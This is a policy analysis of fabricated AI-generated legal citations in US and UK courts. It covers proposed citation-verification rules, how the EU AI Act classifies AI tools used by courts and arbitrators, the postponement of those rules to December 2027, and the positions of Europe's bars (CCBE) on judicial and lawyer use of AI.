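### The argument for new rules

The argument that fabricated citations justify new rules has four premises:

1. Fabricated citations are frequent.
2. They harm courts and opponents.
3. The duties that already exist do not deter them.
4. A new rule would.

The first premise is doubtful for lawyers. The United States has more than a million lawyers, most of whom probably now use AI in some form, so 361 recorded cases in most of a year is a tiny number. Undetected errors would raise it, but opposing lawyers have every reason to look up the cases cited against their clients, so the errors that matter most are likely to come to light. The premise is stronger for litigants in person, who are behind most of the recorded cases in both countries and also seem likely to get worse answers. *Legal Reasoning Is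 Not Lawyering* suggests that models may invent more law when people describe a dispute in everyday language or start from a popular misconception about the law, and may simply accept the misconception.

Fabricated citations clearly do harm, mostly by wasting time and money. In Ayinde the council's solicitor searched for five cases, hired a barrister to help, wrote two letters and attended a hearing, and two senior judges later held another. In Al-Haroun a court employee had to check 45 citations. A New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned in January that such errors waste the opponent's money and the court's time and can damage the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer's own client may also suffer if a good argument goes unmade. Few of these citations seem to have misled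 a judge into a wrong decision, and Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers who cite invented cases still win because they were right on the merits.

It is harder to judge whether existing duties deter lawyers. American cases involving lawyers multiplied after Mata, even though that case was famous and ended in a fine. But the number of lawyers using AI also rose steeply, so each user may have become more careful even as cases increased. The penalties are usually light. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. Courts punish dishonesty more heavily. In one case this year, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from appearing before it for six months. It said it might have been more lenient if they had admitted using AI when they first corrected the errors.

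Litigants in person, who represent themselves, owe no professional duties. A court can still dismiss their case, make them pay costs or, in principle, find them in contempt, but contempt requires proof of what they knew. In an English case in 2025, two litigants in person relied on a summary of a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision. The judge reluctantly decided against contempt proceedings because nobody could be sure that they knew it was fake.

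Whether the fourth premise holds depends on the rule. Declarations of AI use are a poor fit for citations, because a lawyer who unknowingly used an AI search summary will honestly declare that they used no AI. They may suit evidence better, and *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (Legal Futures, 2026) reports that the Civil Justice Council has recommended them there. A ban on using ChatGPT for research would also miss many cases. The tool is identified in only 117 of the American entries involving lawyers, and in roughly 30 to 40 of those it was a product sold to lawyers.

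A duty to confirm that cited authorities exist avoids both problems because it applies with or without AI. Florida has adopted such a duty, Texas has proposed one, and California's bar has proposed something similar for lawyers. Complying also costs little, because the National Archives publishes English judgments online for free, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools that check American citations.

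A stronger rule would require people to attach a copy of what they cite. Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) reports a similar proposal by Shay Elbaum, limited to unpublished cases. Requiring copies of all cited cases would probably have helped a taxpayer who cited nine invented decisions to an English tribunal in 2023, because she would have had to look for them. A friend had supplied the decisions, and she did not know that free websites of judgments existed. The rule would not stop everyone, since the lawyers in Mata responded to a request for copies by filing ones that ChatGPT had written.

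None of these rules prevents the subtler error of citing a real case for something it does not say. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that testers should count this as hallucination too, because a genuine citation does not make a claim reliable. In *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Brinsa describes a Delaware lawyer who learned that his filing contained nonexistent quotations and responded by removing the quotation marks, leaving the inaccurate account of the cases in place. He led the AI subcommittee at his firm, which had an AI policy and had trained over 200 of its staff. The court made him pay $2,500 himself and did not punish the firm. One case cannot show that such policies fail, since a policy that works produces no court ruling, but this one is a reason not to expect much from them.

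Nobody has yet measured whether a duty to confirm citations reduces fabrications. A good test would compare Florida filings from before and after the state's new rule, and also compare them with filings from a state that has no such rule.

### The objection that the duties already exist

The main objection to a new rule is that the lawyers in these cases broke rules that were already strict. BIICL, a research institute for international and comparative law, says of Ayinde that solicitors and barristers owe the same professional obligations whatever tools they use. *Beyond the Mirage*, in the New York State Bar Association's magazine, takes a similar view of a New York appeal in which a lawyer had to pay $5,000 for citing 23 fake cases. It argues that the issue was less the technology than the old duty to check every citation before filing. On this view, a second rule against the same conduct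 adds nothing, and the existing rules need to be enforced.

The objection is largely right about lawyers. The barrister in Ayinde signed the document containing the invented cases, and there is no reason to think she would have been more careful if the form had also asked her to confirm that they were real. But enforcement has been slow and mild. The court could have started contempt proceedings but chose not to, and the regulators have announced no outcome after eighteen months. Faster disciplinary decisions, and costs orders that cover everything the opponent spent, would strengthen the existing duties without a new rule. So would the High Court's promise to question heads of chambers and managing partners.

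Enforcing professional duties cannot reach litigants in person, who have no such duties and account for 59% of the American cases and 64% of the UK ones. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, quoted in Willison (2025), called it a scandal that AI tools have betrayed so many people who cannot afford a lawyer. Heavier penalties would do little for these litigants, because most do not know that a chatbot can invent a case. Requiring them to confirm their citations would alert them in time to correct any errors, particularly if the court's form linked to a free database.

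Requiring a copy of each cited case, or a link to it, also helps opponents because it puts the work of checking on the person who cites the case. Penalties come after the other side has paid someone to search for cases that do not exist, and a litigant in person may be unable to pay the money back. Law360's *Property Lawyers Battle Flood Of AI-Generated Claims* reports that British property lawyers are struggling with long and often meritless AI-written challenges, some of which rest on invented law. Those lawyers act for the other side and may be quick to call a claim meritless, but a link would at least let them find out in a minute whether a case is real.

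The rule could also keep people out of court. Someone facing eviction may give up after reading on a form that a mistaken citation could be treated as contempt, and that would be worse than the landlord's solicitor losing some time. A proportionate rule for litigants in person would therefore make them confirm the cases they cite and provide links to them, let them correct a first mistake, and keep heavier penalties for those who persist after a warning.

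## The EU AI Act's rule for courts

The EU AI Act's strict rule for the justice system, point 8(a) of Annex III, covers AI that helps judges and arbitrators decide cases. Most of the burden falls on the companies that make such tools. The Act has no strict rule about using AI to prepare one side's papers, as the lawyers and litigants who cited invented cases did. Point 8(a) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027.

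The Act has four levels of risk, and only the high-risk level puts heavy duties on products that companies may still sell. An AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if Annex III lists its purpose. The annex covers uses in eight areas, including recruitment, policing, border control and the administration of justice. A stand-alone tool whose use is not listed is not high-risk, however much harm it could do, unless the European Commission adds that use. The duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops and sells the system, and on the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

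The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the most detailed account of how point 8(a) should work. The Commission published it on 19 May, after an original deadline of 2 February (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance vendor's blog post, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the national authorities that enforce the Act will probably start from them.

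### Which systems point 8(a) covers

Point 8(a) applies to AI systems "intended to be used by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help that authority research and interpret facts and law, and apply the law to a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, where a neutral body helps settle a dispute outside court.

"Intended" refers to the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents, regardless of how a judge later uses the product. This is harder to apply to general chatbots, which can summarise court files but also do many unrelated tasks. The European Commission proposes that a system should count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. An exclusion in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising suggested otherwise.

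Taken literally, this would make an ordinary chatbot high-risk unless its maker clearly ruled out judging cases and the other uses in Annex III. Most makers will presumably do so. If a court uses the chatbot to draft judgments anyway, the Act can treat the court as the provider, because the court has given the tool a high-risk purpose. The court would then owe duties that only the chatbot's maker could realistically meet, such as documenting how the system works. Nobody has settled whether one judge's occasional use is enough to make the court a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how the Act divides responsibility.

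The Act does not define "judicial authority". The European Commission includes courts and judges in the term, and suggests following the Court of Justice, which looks for an independent body with the power to make binding decisions in the administration of justice. The Commission leaves out notaries, the bodies that manage the courts, and regulators that decide cases as administrative bodies, such as competition authorities. A tool that helps a court review a regulator's fine could still be high-risk.

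Public prosecutors are harder to classify. The Commission generally puts them under Annex III's law enforcement entries, which include lie detectors and systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence. But prosecutors may also be judicial authorities if national law makes them independent enough. The Court of Justice held in 2019 that the prosecutors' offices in Lübeck and Zwickau, in Germany, did not qualify to issue European arrest warrants because the government could influence them. None of the law enforcement entries covers a tool that helps prosecutors interpret the law, so such a tool might be high-risk only in countries where prosecutors count as judicial authorities, although the Commission expects classification to be uniform across the EU.

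The words "on their behalf" stop a court from avoiding the rule by outsourcing its work. A system can be high-risk if a company commissioned by the court uses it to analyse case material, or if a court-appointed expert uses it to write a report. The rule does not cover experts hired by one of the parties.

Lawyers' tools fall outside point 8(a) for the same reason. Lawyers act for clients, so the Commission excludes systems meant for parties and their lawyers, including those that help prepare court documents. A company that sells an AI research assistant only to law firms therefore has no high-risk duties under this point, but it might if it sold the same software to judges. European bar associations have taken a close interest in the rule, although it puts no duties on their members' ordinary work.

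Risk is a good reason to treat judges' tools more strictly than lawyers'. An opponent can challenge a lawyer's mistake and the judge can reject it, whereas a judge's mistake binds the parties unless they appeal. This reason is weaker when nobody is there to object, as in an undefended debt claim, where the judge may read no account of the law except the one by the creditor's lawyer. The Act leaves the risk of unchallenged mistakes by lawyers to each country's professional and court rules, so on this point EU lawyers are in much the same position as English ones.

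The system must also assist with judicial work. Point 8(a) joins "researching and interpreting" to "applying the law" with "and", which could mean a system must help with both. The Commission reads them as alternatives, because help with either can strongly affect a decision. A provider could contest that reading in court. If it won, a tool that interpreted statutes for judges but never applied them to a case would fall outside the rule.

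Requiring a judge to review every draft does not take a judgment-drafting tool out of the high-risk class. Otherwise point 8(a) would cover almost nothing, since it concerns systems that assist a judge and a judge is by definition involved. The Act does not expressly ban AI systems from deciding cases alone. One of its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity", but a recital creates no duty by itself. National law can create one, and Italy's 2025 statute does so by reserving such decisions to judges.

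In alternative dispute resolution, a tool is high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. Arbitration qualifies because an arbitrator's award is generally final and courts enforce it. Mediation usually does not, because the parties are free to refuse a settlement. The outcome need only bind one side, as in consumer schemes whose decisions bind only the trader. The Commission's list of possible dispute resolution bodies includes professional regulators, such as those for the legal profession. A bar that used AI to help decide clients' complaints about their lawyers could therefore be running a high-risk system if the bar's decisions were binding.

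### The Article 6(3) filter

A tool that fits point 8(a) can still be exempt from the high-risk duties under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that the tool meets one of four conditions, which the European Commission wants read narrowly.

- **A narrow procedural task.** A tool might pull the names of parties, lawyers and witnesses out of a claim so that court staff can send summonses. If it also labelled documents as more or less useful to the judge, it would be making a value judgment and would no longer qualify.
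- **Improving work that a person has finished.** Proofreading a judgment qualifies if the content stays the same. So does comparing a judge's draft with the case file and listing factual points that the draft misses, as long as the tool does not suggest the answers.
- **Detecting patterns in past decisions.** The Commission gives no court example. A plausible one is a tool that compares the compensation in a finished judgment with earlier awards and flags an unusual figure. The judge would have to review the flag properly before changing anything, and the tool could not propose a new figure.
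- **A preparatory task.** Where a court receives thousands of similar claims, a tool might extract the facts from each one and group those that resemble each other.

The filter never covers a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate, for example, their reliability, behaviour or finances. If the tool that groups similar claims also scored each claimant's honesty from earlier lawsuits, it would be high-risk, because the scoring evaluates a person, even though the grouping alone could count as preparation. The tool that flags unusual awards would also be high-risk if it profiled individual judges. The Commission gives a similar example from recruitment, in which a tool looks for inconsistent hiring decisions by evaluating the recruiters' characteristics.

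Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk classification by dividing a system into parts that look harmless. The Commission gives the example of a system for repetitive cases that groups the claims, finds similar past decisions and proposes text for the new decision. The grouping would be exempt on its own, but the Commission treats the whole system as high-risk because it assesses the parts' combined effect on the decision. It would treat linked AI agents the same way.

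The main weakness of the filter is that the provider decides whether it applies, and nobody has to approve that assessment beforehand. The provider must write down its reasons before it sells the system and must register the system in an EU database. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk duties, keeps both requirements but reduces what the database entry must contain. Authorities can demand to see the assessment, order the provider to comply, and fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

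*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament make a similar complaint about another part of the Act. They object that the most demanding duties for the most powerful AI models depend on what providers declare about themselves. For court tools, a simple partial remedy is for the court to refuse to buy an exempted system until it has read the provider's assessment.

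### Where the draft draws the line

The Commission's examples show how fine the distinctions are.

| Tool for a court | Class in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts judgments or their reasoning | High-risk | Helps to interpret the law and apply it |
| Drafts small claims decisions or orders to pay an undisputed debt | High-risk | Too close to the decision for the filter |
| Analyses a case's facts and suggests which precedents apply | High-risk | Connects the law to the facts |
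| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside | Only retrieves sources |
| Transcribes hearings | Outside | Records without analysing |
| Builds a timeline of events from the evidence | Outside | Organises material without evaluating it |
| Assigns cases to judges by specialism and workload | Outside | Administrative work |
| Sorts new claims by type of case | Exempt | Narrow or preparatory, unless it also recommends which claims to admit |
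| Searches a public case-law database in plain language and summarises the results | Exempt | Narrow procedural task |

AI that handles orders to pay is high-risk however small the debt, so the classification depends on the kind of task, not the amount at stake. There are reasons to apply the rule even to an undisputed €50 debt, though it looks disproportionate there. A debtor who ignores the court's letter will never point out an error, and a faulty system could repeat it in thousands of cases. A court that finds the duties too heavy can instead automate these orders with software that only follows fixed rules written by people, which the Act does not count as AI.

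The Commission is less convincing when it describes software that reconstructs the order of events from different pieces of evidence as merely organising the material. The software has to choose which events to include and what to do when two documents give different dates. In a fraud or unfair dismissal case, the order of events may be what is in dispute, and a judge who starts from the timeline may never notice an email that the software left out. The Commission accepts that a tool that summarises a hearing or selects the key arguments could be high-risk, and producing a timeline also involves selecting material.

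Transcription is easier to defend because a transcript does not interpret anything, and the parties can check a disputed passage against the recording. Still, the Commission acknowledges that mistakes in a transcript can affect people's fundamental rights.

The distinction between search tools may be the hardest to apply. A search engine that finds cases by keyword is outside the rule, and one that accepts questions in plain language is exempt. A tool that selects precedents by analysing the facts of the case is high-risk. But a judge can type the facts of a case into a plain-language search tool, and modern tools will usually return cases with similar facts, which is close to what the high-risk tool does. The two products differ mainly in the purpose their providers state.

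### What providers and courts must do

According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, from a law firm, the July 2026 amendment keeps the Act's core requirements. Before selling a judgment-drafting tool to courts, a company will have to:

- identify the risks to people's rights and reduce them, and keep doing so for as long as the system is on sale;
- train and test the system on relevant and representative data, and check the data for bias;
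- write technical documentation, and instructions that tell the court how accurate the system is and what its limits are;
- design the system to keep automatic logs, and to let a judge understand, override or stop it;
- run a quality management system covering design, testing and complaints;
- assess whether the system complies, sign a declaration that it does, and register it in the EU database.

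After the sale, the company must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents, which include breaches of fundamental rights.

The duty to state a system's accuracy would help courts. Lawyers have no equivalent right, and had to learn from independent researchers how often their research tools hallucinate. The duty on data is harder to apply, because a system trained on a representative set of a country's past judgments may still reproduce any bias in them.

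Companies assess their own compliance for every use in Annex III except some biometric systems, which may need an outside assessor. Court tools therefore need no independent check before sale, even though they belong to the strictest class of products the Act permits. National authorities can investigate afterwards. For court tools, these must be data protection authorities or similarly independent bodies, and they may not interfere with judicial work.

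A court that uses the tool is normally its deployer. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to trained people with real authority, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it finds a serious risk, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider. As a public body, it must register its use of the tool, and it must tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them.

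Before first using the system, the court must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. This describes how and how often the court will use the system, whom it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the court will do if something goes wrong. The court then sends the results to the national authority. In *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* (16 November 2026), the European Commission invites comments on a standard questionnaire until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the questionnaire once the Commission finalises it.

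Assessing a system before use is useful for harms that are hard to notice later, such as a timeline that nudges judges towards one side. To spare hundreds of courts from repeating the paperwork for one national system, the Act lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. It is unclear whether the deployer of a national system would be each court or the ministry that bought it. The duty to assess applies mainly to public bodies and private ones that provide public services, so a commercial arbitration centre may be exempt even when its tool is high-risk.

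People affected by a decision also have the right to have the deployer explain what role the system played in reaching it and what the main elements of the decision were. Judges already give reasons for their judgments, so only the explanation of the AI's role is new. That could matter on appeal, where a party might argue that the judge relied too heavily on the system's draft. However, the right applies only to decisions taken "on the basis of" the system's output, and a judge could say that the draft was only one of many things they read. The logs might show otherwise, but the Act does not expressly entitle the parties to see them.

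A company that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies. Each country decides how far its authorities may fine public bodies, so in some countries a court that ignores its duties may face no fine.

### The delay to December 2027

The original timetable depended on unfinished technical standards. A company that follows the EU's official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. Marcelin (2026), a European Parliament researcher, reports in *AI Act – Implementation timeline* that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management. Several countries had also been slow to set up authorities to enforce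 the rules.

The European Union gave these problems as its reason for the delay, arguing that keeping the original date was not worth the extra cost of complying without standards or guidance. This is a fair argument for a small company that sells to courts, because it would have had to guess how much accuracy was enough and risk a large fine if it guessed wrong. The argument is weaker for the duties on courts, which do not need a European standard to train their judges or to tell the parties that they are using AI. The EU could have delayed the technical requirements and kept at least those duties on the original date, although a court does need the provider's instructions to oversee a system well.

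The most obvious objection to the delay is that it leaves people whose cases AI helps to decide without the main protections for another sixteen months. That is hard to reconcile with the EU's description of its amendments as simplifying the rules without lowering the level of protection. The delay also makes these people bear the consequences of deadlines they had no part in missing. Because the new date is fixed, companies will be able to repeat the argument that worked this time if the standards are late again.

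The exception for older systems prolongs the effect of the delay. A provider that sells a system before the high-risk rules start can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The European Commission's draft, which describes the exception as it stood before the July amendment, gives a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. A court could therefore buy a judgment-drafting tool in 2029 that had never met the high-risk requirements. A private arbitration centre has no such deadline and could keep an old system indefinitely.

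The exception may be narrower in practice, because AI products change quickly and a significant redesign ends it. It still gives providers a reason to release court tools before December 2027 and then avoid major improvements, even though improvements tend to reduce the software's errors.

Some of the Act already applies to courts and law firms. Since February 2025 nobody in the EU may use AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on their profile or personality traits. Organisations that use AI, including law firms, must help their staff understand it, although since July 2026 they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. This duty is one of the few in the Act that cover lawyers' everyday use of AI. Since August 2026 the makers of chatbots that answer the public's questions on court or law firm websites have had to ensure that people know they are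 dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

The right to an explanation seems to have applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the rules that the amendment postponed. Those rules classify systems as high-risk and set the duties that follow. Since the classification rules have not started, there is probably no high-risk system to which the right could apply. For now, a litigant who suspects that a judge used AI must rely on data protection law, national procedure and the general right to a fair trial.

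## What Europe's bars asked for

Europe's bars asked the European Commission to apply the AI Act's strict rule to almost all AI that helps judges decide cases, but not to lawyers' own tools. They made this request through the Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe (CCBE), which represents more than a million lawyers in 46 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. While the Commission was preparing its guidelines on high-risk systems, the CCBE (2025) wrote a response, dated 20 September, that classifies thirteen uses of AI in the justice system.

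The CCBE classed four uses as high-risk and eight as not high-risk, and was unsure about one. The four high-risk uses all involve a judge, a prosecutor or a court-appointed expert. It classed every use by a lawyer as not high-risk. That suits the CCBE's members, but it also follows from the text of point 8(a), which covers tools for judicial authorities, for those who act on their behalf and for bodies that settle disputes out of court, but not tools for the parties' lawyers. In its draft of May 2026, the Commission reached similar answers in most of these cases. Many of those answers follow from the text, so the agreement does not show that the bars persuaded the Commission.

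| Use of AI | CCBE | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A judge approves a judgment that AI drafted | High-risk | High-risk |
| A judge searches for case law and legal literature | High-risk | Mostly not, unless the tool interprets the law or picks precedents to fit the facts |
| A court-appointed expert writes a report with AI | High-risk | High-risk in some cases |
| A prosecutor has AI select evidence for a request to a judge | High-risk, at least where prosecutors count as judicial authorities | Depends on the prosecutors' independence and the tool's purpose |
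| A judge checks the spelling and grammar of a draft | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| An expert hired by one party writes a report with AI | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| A lawyer unknowingly files sources that AI invented | Not high-risk | Not high-risk |
| An arbitration uses AI transcripts of witness testimony | Unsure | Not high-risk if the tool only transcribes |

### Judges who rely on AI

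The CCBE's main worry about judges is rubber-stamping, or approving AI output without forming their own view. The risk is clearest when an AI system reads the parties' submissions and exhibits and drafts a judgment for the judge to approve. To check the draft thoroughly, the judge must read the case file, which is much of the work the tool was supposed to save. Judges who read the file first and use AI only for the writing run less risk. An appeal court would struggle to tell which approach a judge took, because both produce a well-organised judgment.

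More surprisingly, the CCBE wants a judge's search for case law to count as high-risk. It concedes that the wording is unclear, since a search may not involve the facts of any particular case, and that the Article 6(3) filter might exempt the tool. But it argues that the tool may invent a case or misstate a rule, and that a judge who adopts the result unchecked may reach the wrong decision.

Judges also research points that nobody has argued. For instance, a court must not uphold an agreement that breaks competition law, even if neither side mentions the problem. If the judge uses AI to find the law and never shows the parties what it found, they can't point out a mistake. The CCBE thinks the harm is greatest when the parties cannot appeal.

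That is a strong argument for telling the parties, but a weaker one for regulating the tool. A judge who misreads a textbook and keeps quiet about it does the same harm. The high-risk duties would require the tool's provider to test it and state its accuracy, which should reduce errors, but they would not require the judge to show the parties what the search found. A procedural rule can require that disclosure whether or not the judge used AI. French civil judges, for example, may not base a decision on a legal ground they raised themselves without first inviting the parties to comment.

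The Commission's draft would not class most search tools as high-risk, including some that summarise what they find. For simple retrieval, this is more proportionate than the bars' position, because a search engine that returns judgments from a court's own database does not invent them. The exemption is harder to justify for summaries, which can misdescribe a real case, and a judge who reads only the summary will miss the error. The Commission and the bars are closer on chatbots that answer legal questions, since the Commission would probably class a tool as high-risk if it draws its own legal conclusions from several sources.

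The CCBE also wants the rule to cover court-appointed experts who use AI to examine documents and report their findings. Judges rely heavily on these reports, which often decide the case. The Commission agrees only where the expert is carrying out a task that the court has set, on its instructions and under its control. It is not enough that the report ends up in the proceedings.

### Filings that the other side can test

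The CCBE classes the use of AI by an expert hired by one party as not high-risk, even though that expert may use the same software and write much the same report. In its example, an expert in a patent dispute uses AI to compare two technologies to help show that one infringes the other's patent. The CCBE's first reason is the wording of point 8(a), because this expert does not act for the court. It adds that the other side's lawyer will examine the report and that the court will treat it as sceptically as anything else a party submits.

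On lawyers who file invented sources, the CCBE relies on the wording rather than on this argument from adversarial testing. It adds that the filter would exempt the tool anyway because the task is narrow or preparatory. That second point is hard to reconcile with its view of judges. A lawyer and a judge may use the same tool to find case law, but the CCBE regards the task as narrow only when the lawyer does it. The testing argument better justifies the difference, because a lawyer's mistake still has to get past an opponent and a judge before it affects the result.

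The Ayinde case supports the argument, since the council's solicitor looked for the five invented cases and reported that they could not be found. Courts can also punish lawyers without the AI Act. In November 2026 the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU court, banned a Romanian lawyer over a submission full of inaccuracies and citation mistakes (So, 2026, *European human rights court bans Romanian lawyer over AI use*).

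The argument depends on the other side having a lawyer, as both sides in a patent dispute almost always do. Suppose a landlord's lawyer files an AI-written argument against a tenant without a lawyer, and it cites a real decision on eviction notices for a rule the decision does not contain. The tenant could find out that the decision exists, but would need some legal training to see that it does not contain the rule. That leaves only the judge to check the filing, and if the judge has a long list of cases and looks up the point with a similar AI tool, the tool may well repeat the mistake.

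When one side has no lawyer, the case for leaving lawyers' tools alone gets weaker and the case for regulating judges' tools gets stronger. That still doesn't mean lawyers' tools should be classed as high-risk. A company that sells research software can't know whom its customers will face in court, so the duties would apply to every sale to protect people in only some cases. A court rule could apply to just those cases, requiring a lawyer whose opponent has no lawyer to supply each cited decision and mark the passage relied on. This would take a few minutes per decision, and the tenant or the judge could then compare the passage with the lawyer's claim.

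Challenge by the opposing side is least effective against false memories. In the last of the thirteen cases, a witness prepares for court with an AI system that asks her questions about the documents, and it invents facts that change what she remembers. The CCBE finds this concerning but not high-risk. It argues that witnesses have always misremembered and that questioning in court can help them remember correctly. That is true of ordinary lapses, but a witness who has come to believe a false detail will repeat it under questioning.

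The CCBE imagines two parties who start an arbitration, then agree to let an AI system read all the submissions and decide the dispute. They present the outcome to the arbitrators as a settlement, and the arbitrators turn it into an award that courts in most countries will enforce. The CCBE says this use is not high-risk, because the arbitrators do not use the system and usually do not know how parties reach a settlement. An AI system could therefore decide a whole case without counting as high-risk, while one that a judge uses to search for precedents would count. Consent justifies this between two well-advised companies, but it is a poor justification if one side is a consumer or an employee who accepted the procedure in a standard contract.

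The Commission does not discuss that example, though its draft notes that courts can make some mediated agreements enforceable. Arbitrators also want the boundary settled. *We have signed a letter to the EU Commission about AI* (2026), by the arbitrators' professional body Ciarb, describes a joint letter from Ciarb and 15 other arbitral institutions. They ask for the duties to apply to systems that tribunals use for decision-making and adjudication.

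### Human oversight and Article 22 of the GDPR

The CCBE has long argued that people should have a right to a human judge. In a statement on AI in justice and policing, the CCBE (2023) called for that right at every stage of proceedings, for judges to take full responsibility for all decisions, and for rules to be in place before courts or police use any AI. It also wanted a ban on predictive and profiling tools in criminal justice that was broader than the one in the AI Act.

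By 2025, Europe's bars were saying that a judge's oversight of AI must involve critical judgment. They said people need enough time and information to reach their own assessment, and the institution using the AI should have ways to check that oversight is happening. The AI Act requires courts to assign oversight to trained people with real authority, but a trained judge with ten minutes for each case is still likely to approve the AI's output without properly checking it.

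The CCBE does not explain how a court would check. Counting how often judges change the drafts would help a little, but a very low figure could mean either excellent drafts or careless reading. To tell which, a court could put deliberate errors into practice drafts and see how many its judges catch. To protect judicial independence, it would have to publish only overall results and keep the results out of decisions about any judge's career.

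The CCBE also asked the Commission to clarify how point 8(a) relates to Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Exceptions apply, for instance when a law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards.

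The word "solely" limits this protection, because a judge who signs an AI draft after a quick look has still taken part in the decision. The CCBE gives the example of a prosecutor who requests precautionary measures, such as detention before trial, using software that ranks the evidence from an investigation and selects what to show the judge. The decision is not formally automated, because the judge still makes it. The GDPR also doesn't cover this example, since a separate EU directive governs personal data in criminal investigations and has its own rule on automated decisions.

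In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA had scored how likely a person was to repay, and a lender refused that person a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. Otherwise each company could say the other was responsible, and the person would have no protection from either.

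The same reasoning could apply to courts. If a judge relies heavily on an AI draft, the draft may be the real decision, even if the judge signs it. But the ruling concerned a number that predicts how a person will behave, and it is unclear whether the ruling extends to a text that a judge is legally bound to assess independently. The Commission's draft section on courts does not settle the question, but it mentions a narrower safeguard for consumer disputes outside court. A 2025 amendment to EU law entitles people in those disputes to know about automated decision-making and to request a human review of the outcome.

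Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the right it grants with a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed. The CCBE (2026) objected in March that organisations could then automate a decision even when they had other options, and that anyone contesting a decision would have to prove that the conditions for automation had not been met.

### The CCBE's advice to lawyers

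The CCBE offers its own profession guidance, which is not binding unless a national bar adopts it. In October, two weeks after its response to the Commission, the CCBE (2025) published a guide to generative AI for lawyers that covers risks including hallucinations, bias and data protection. The CCBE also sees advantages, such as greater efficiency, according to *CCBE Issues Guidance on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* (Pingen, 2025).

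A summary from the Hamburg bar, RAK Hamburg, highlights the guide's warning about "automation complacency". Lawyers who adopt a biased tool's results without questioning them no longer give objective advice. This is the same failing as rubber-stamping, but the CCBE wants binding law against it only for judges. Treating lawyers differently is defensible in a contested case, where others will examine their work, but harder to defend for advice that never reaches a court, because the client may be the only person who reads it.

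The CCBE's latest guide, which the CCBE (2026) published in March, is more technical. It starts from a lawyer's professional duty to understand the essentials of the technology, and then compares four ways of running a generative AI model:

- On the firm's own computers in its office. Client data never leaves the lawyer's control, and in some countries the police need special approval to search a law office. The firm has to handle security itself, and large models need expensive hardware.
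- On the firm's own computers in a rented data centre. The firm keeps nearly the same control, but someone could tamper with the machines, and the extra protection from searches may not apply.
- On rented cloud computers, with a model that the firm chooses. This is cheaper, and the firm can usually choose the region where its data stays. Large cloud providers often refuse to promise that they will tell the lawyer at once about a search or seizure.
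- Through a supplier's ready-made service. This is the easiest option and sometimes the only way to use the most powerful models, but client data leaves the firm and the supplier controls the system.

The CCBE estimated that in 2025 the hardware to run the most capable models at commercial speed cost about €6 million, plus €50,000 a month for power. Few law firms could consider that, although smaller models that run on ordinary equipment have improved. The CCBE gives lawyers a list of questions about ready-made services: whether the supplier will train its models on what the lawyer types, which of its staff can read the data, how long backups survive after the lawyer deletes a file, and which country's law applies.

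These are the right questions, but the CCBE admits that big suppliers often refuse to negotiate their contracts. A small firm that gets a bad answer can only go elsewhere or keep client information out of the tool. A bar could get further by negotiating standard terms for all its members, since a supplier has more reason to listen to a national profession than to a three-person firm.

### The delay

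The CCBE accepted the reasons for postponing the high-risk rules but warned of a "regulatory vacuum", since courts and police are already using AI. In its March comments on the proposed amendment, it supported a suggestion from the EU's data protection authorities to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. The proposal would also have cut the duty to ensure that staff, including those in courts, understand AI well enough, and the public registration of tools that providers have exempted through the filter. The CCBE asked the EU to keep both. It argued that even a tool that only sorts documents or sets priorities can influence how a case develops and when the judge decides it.

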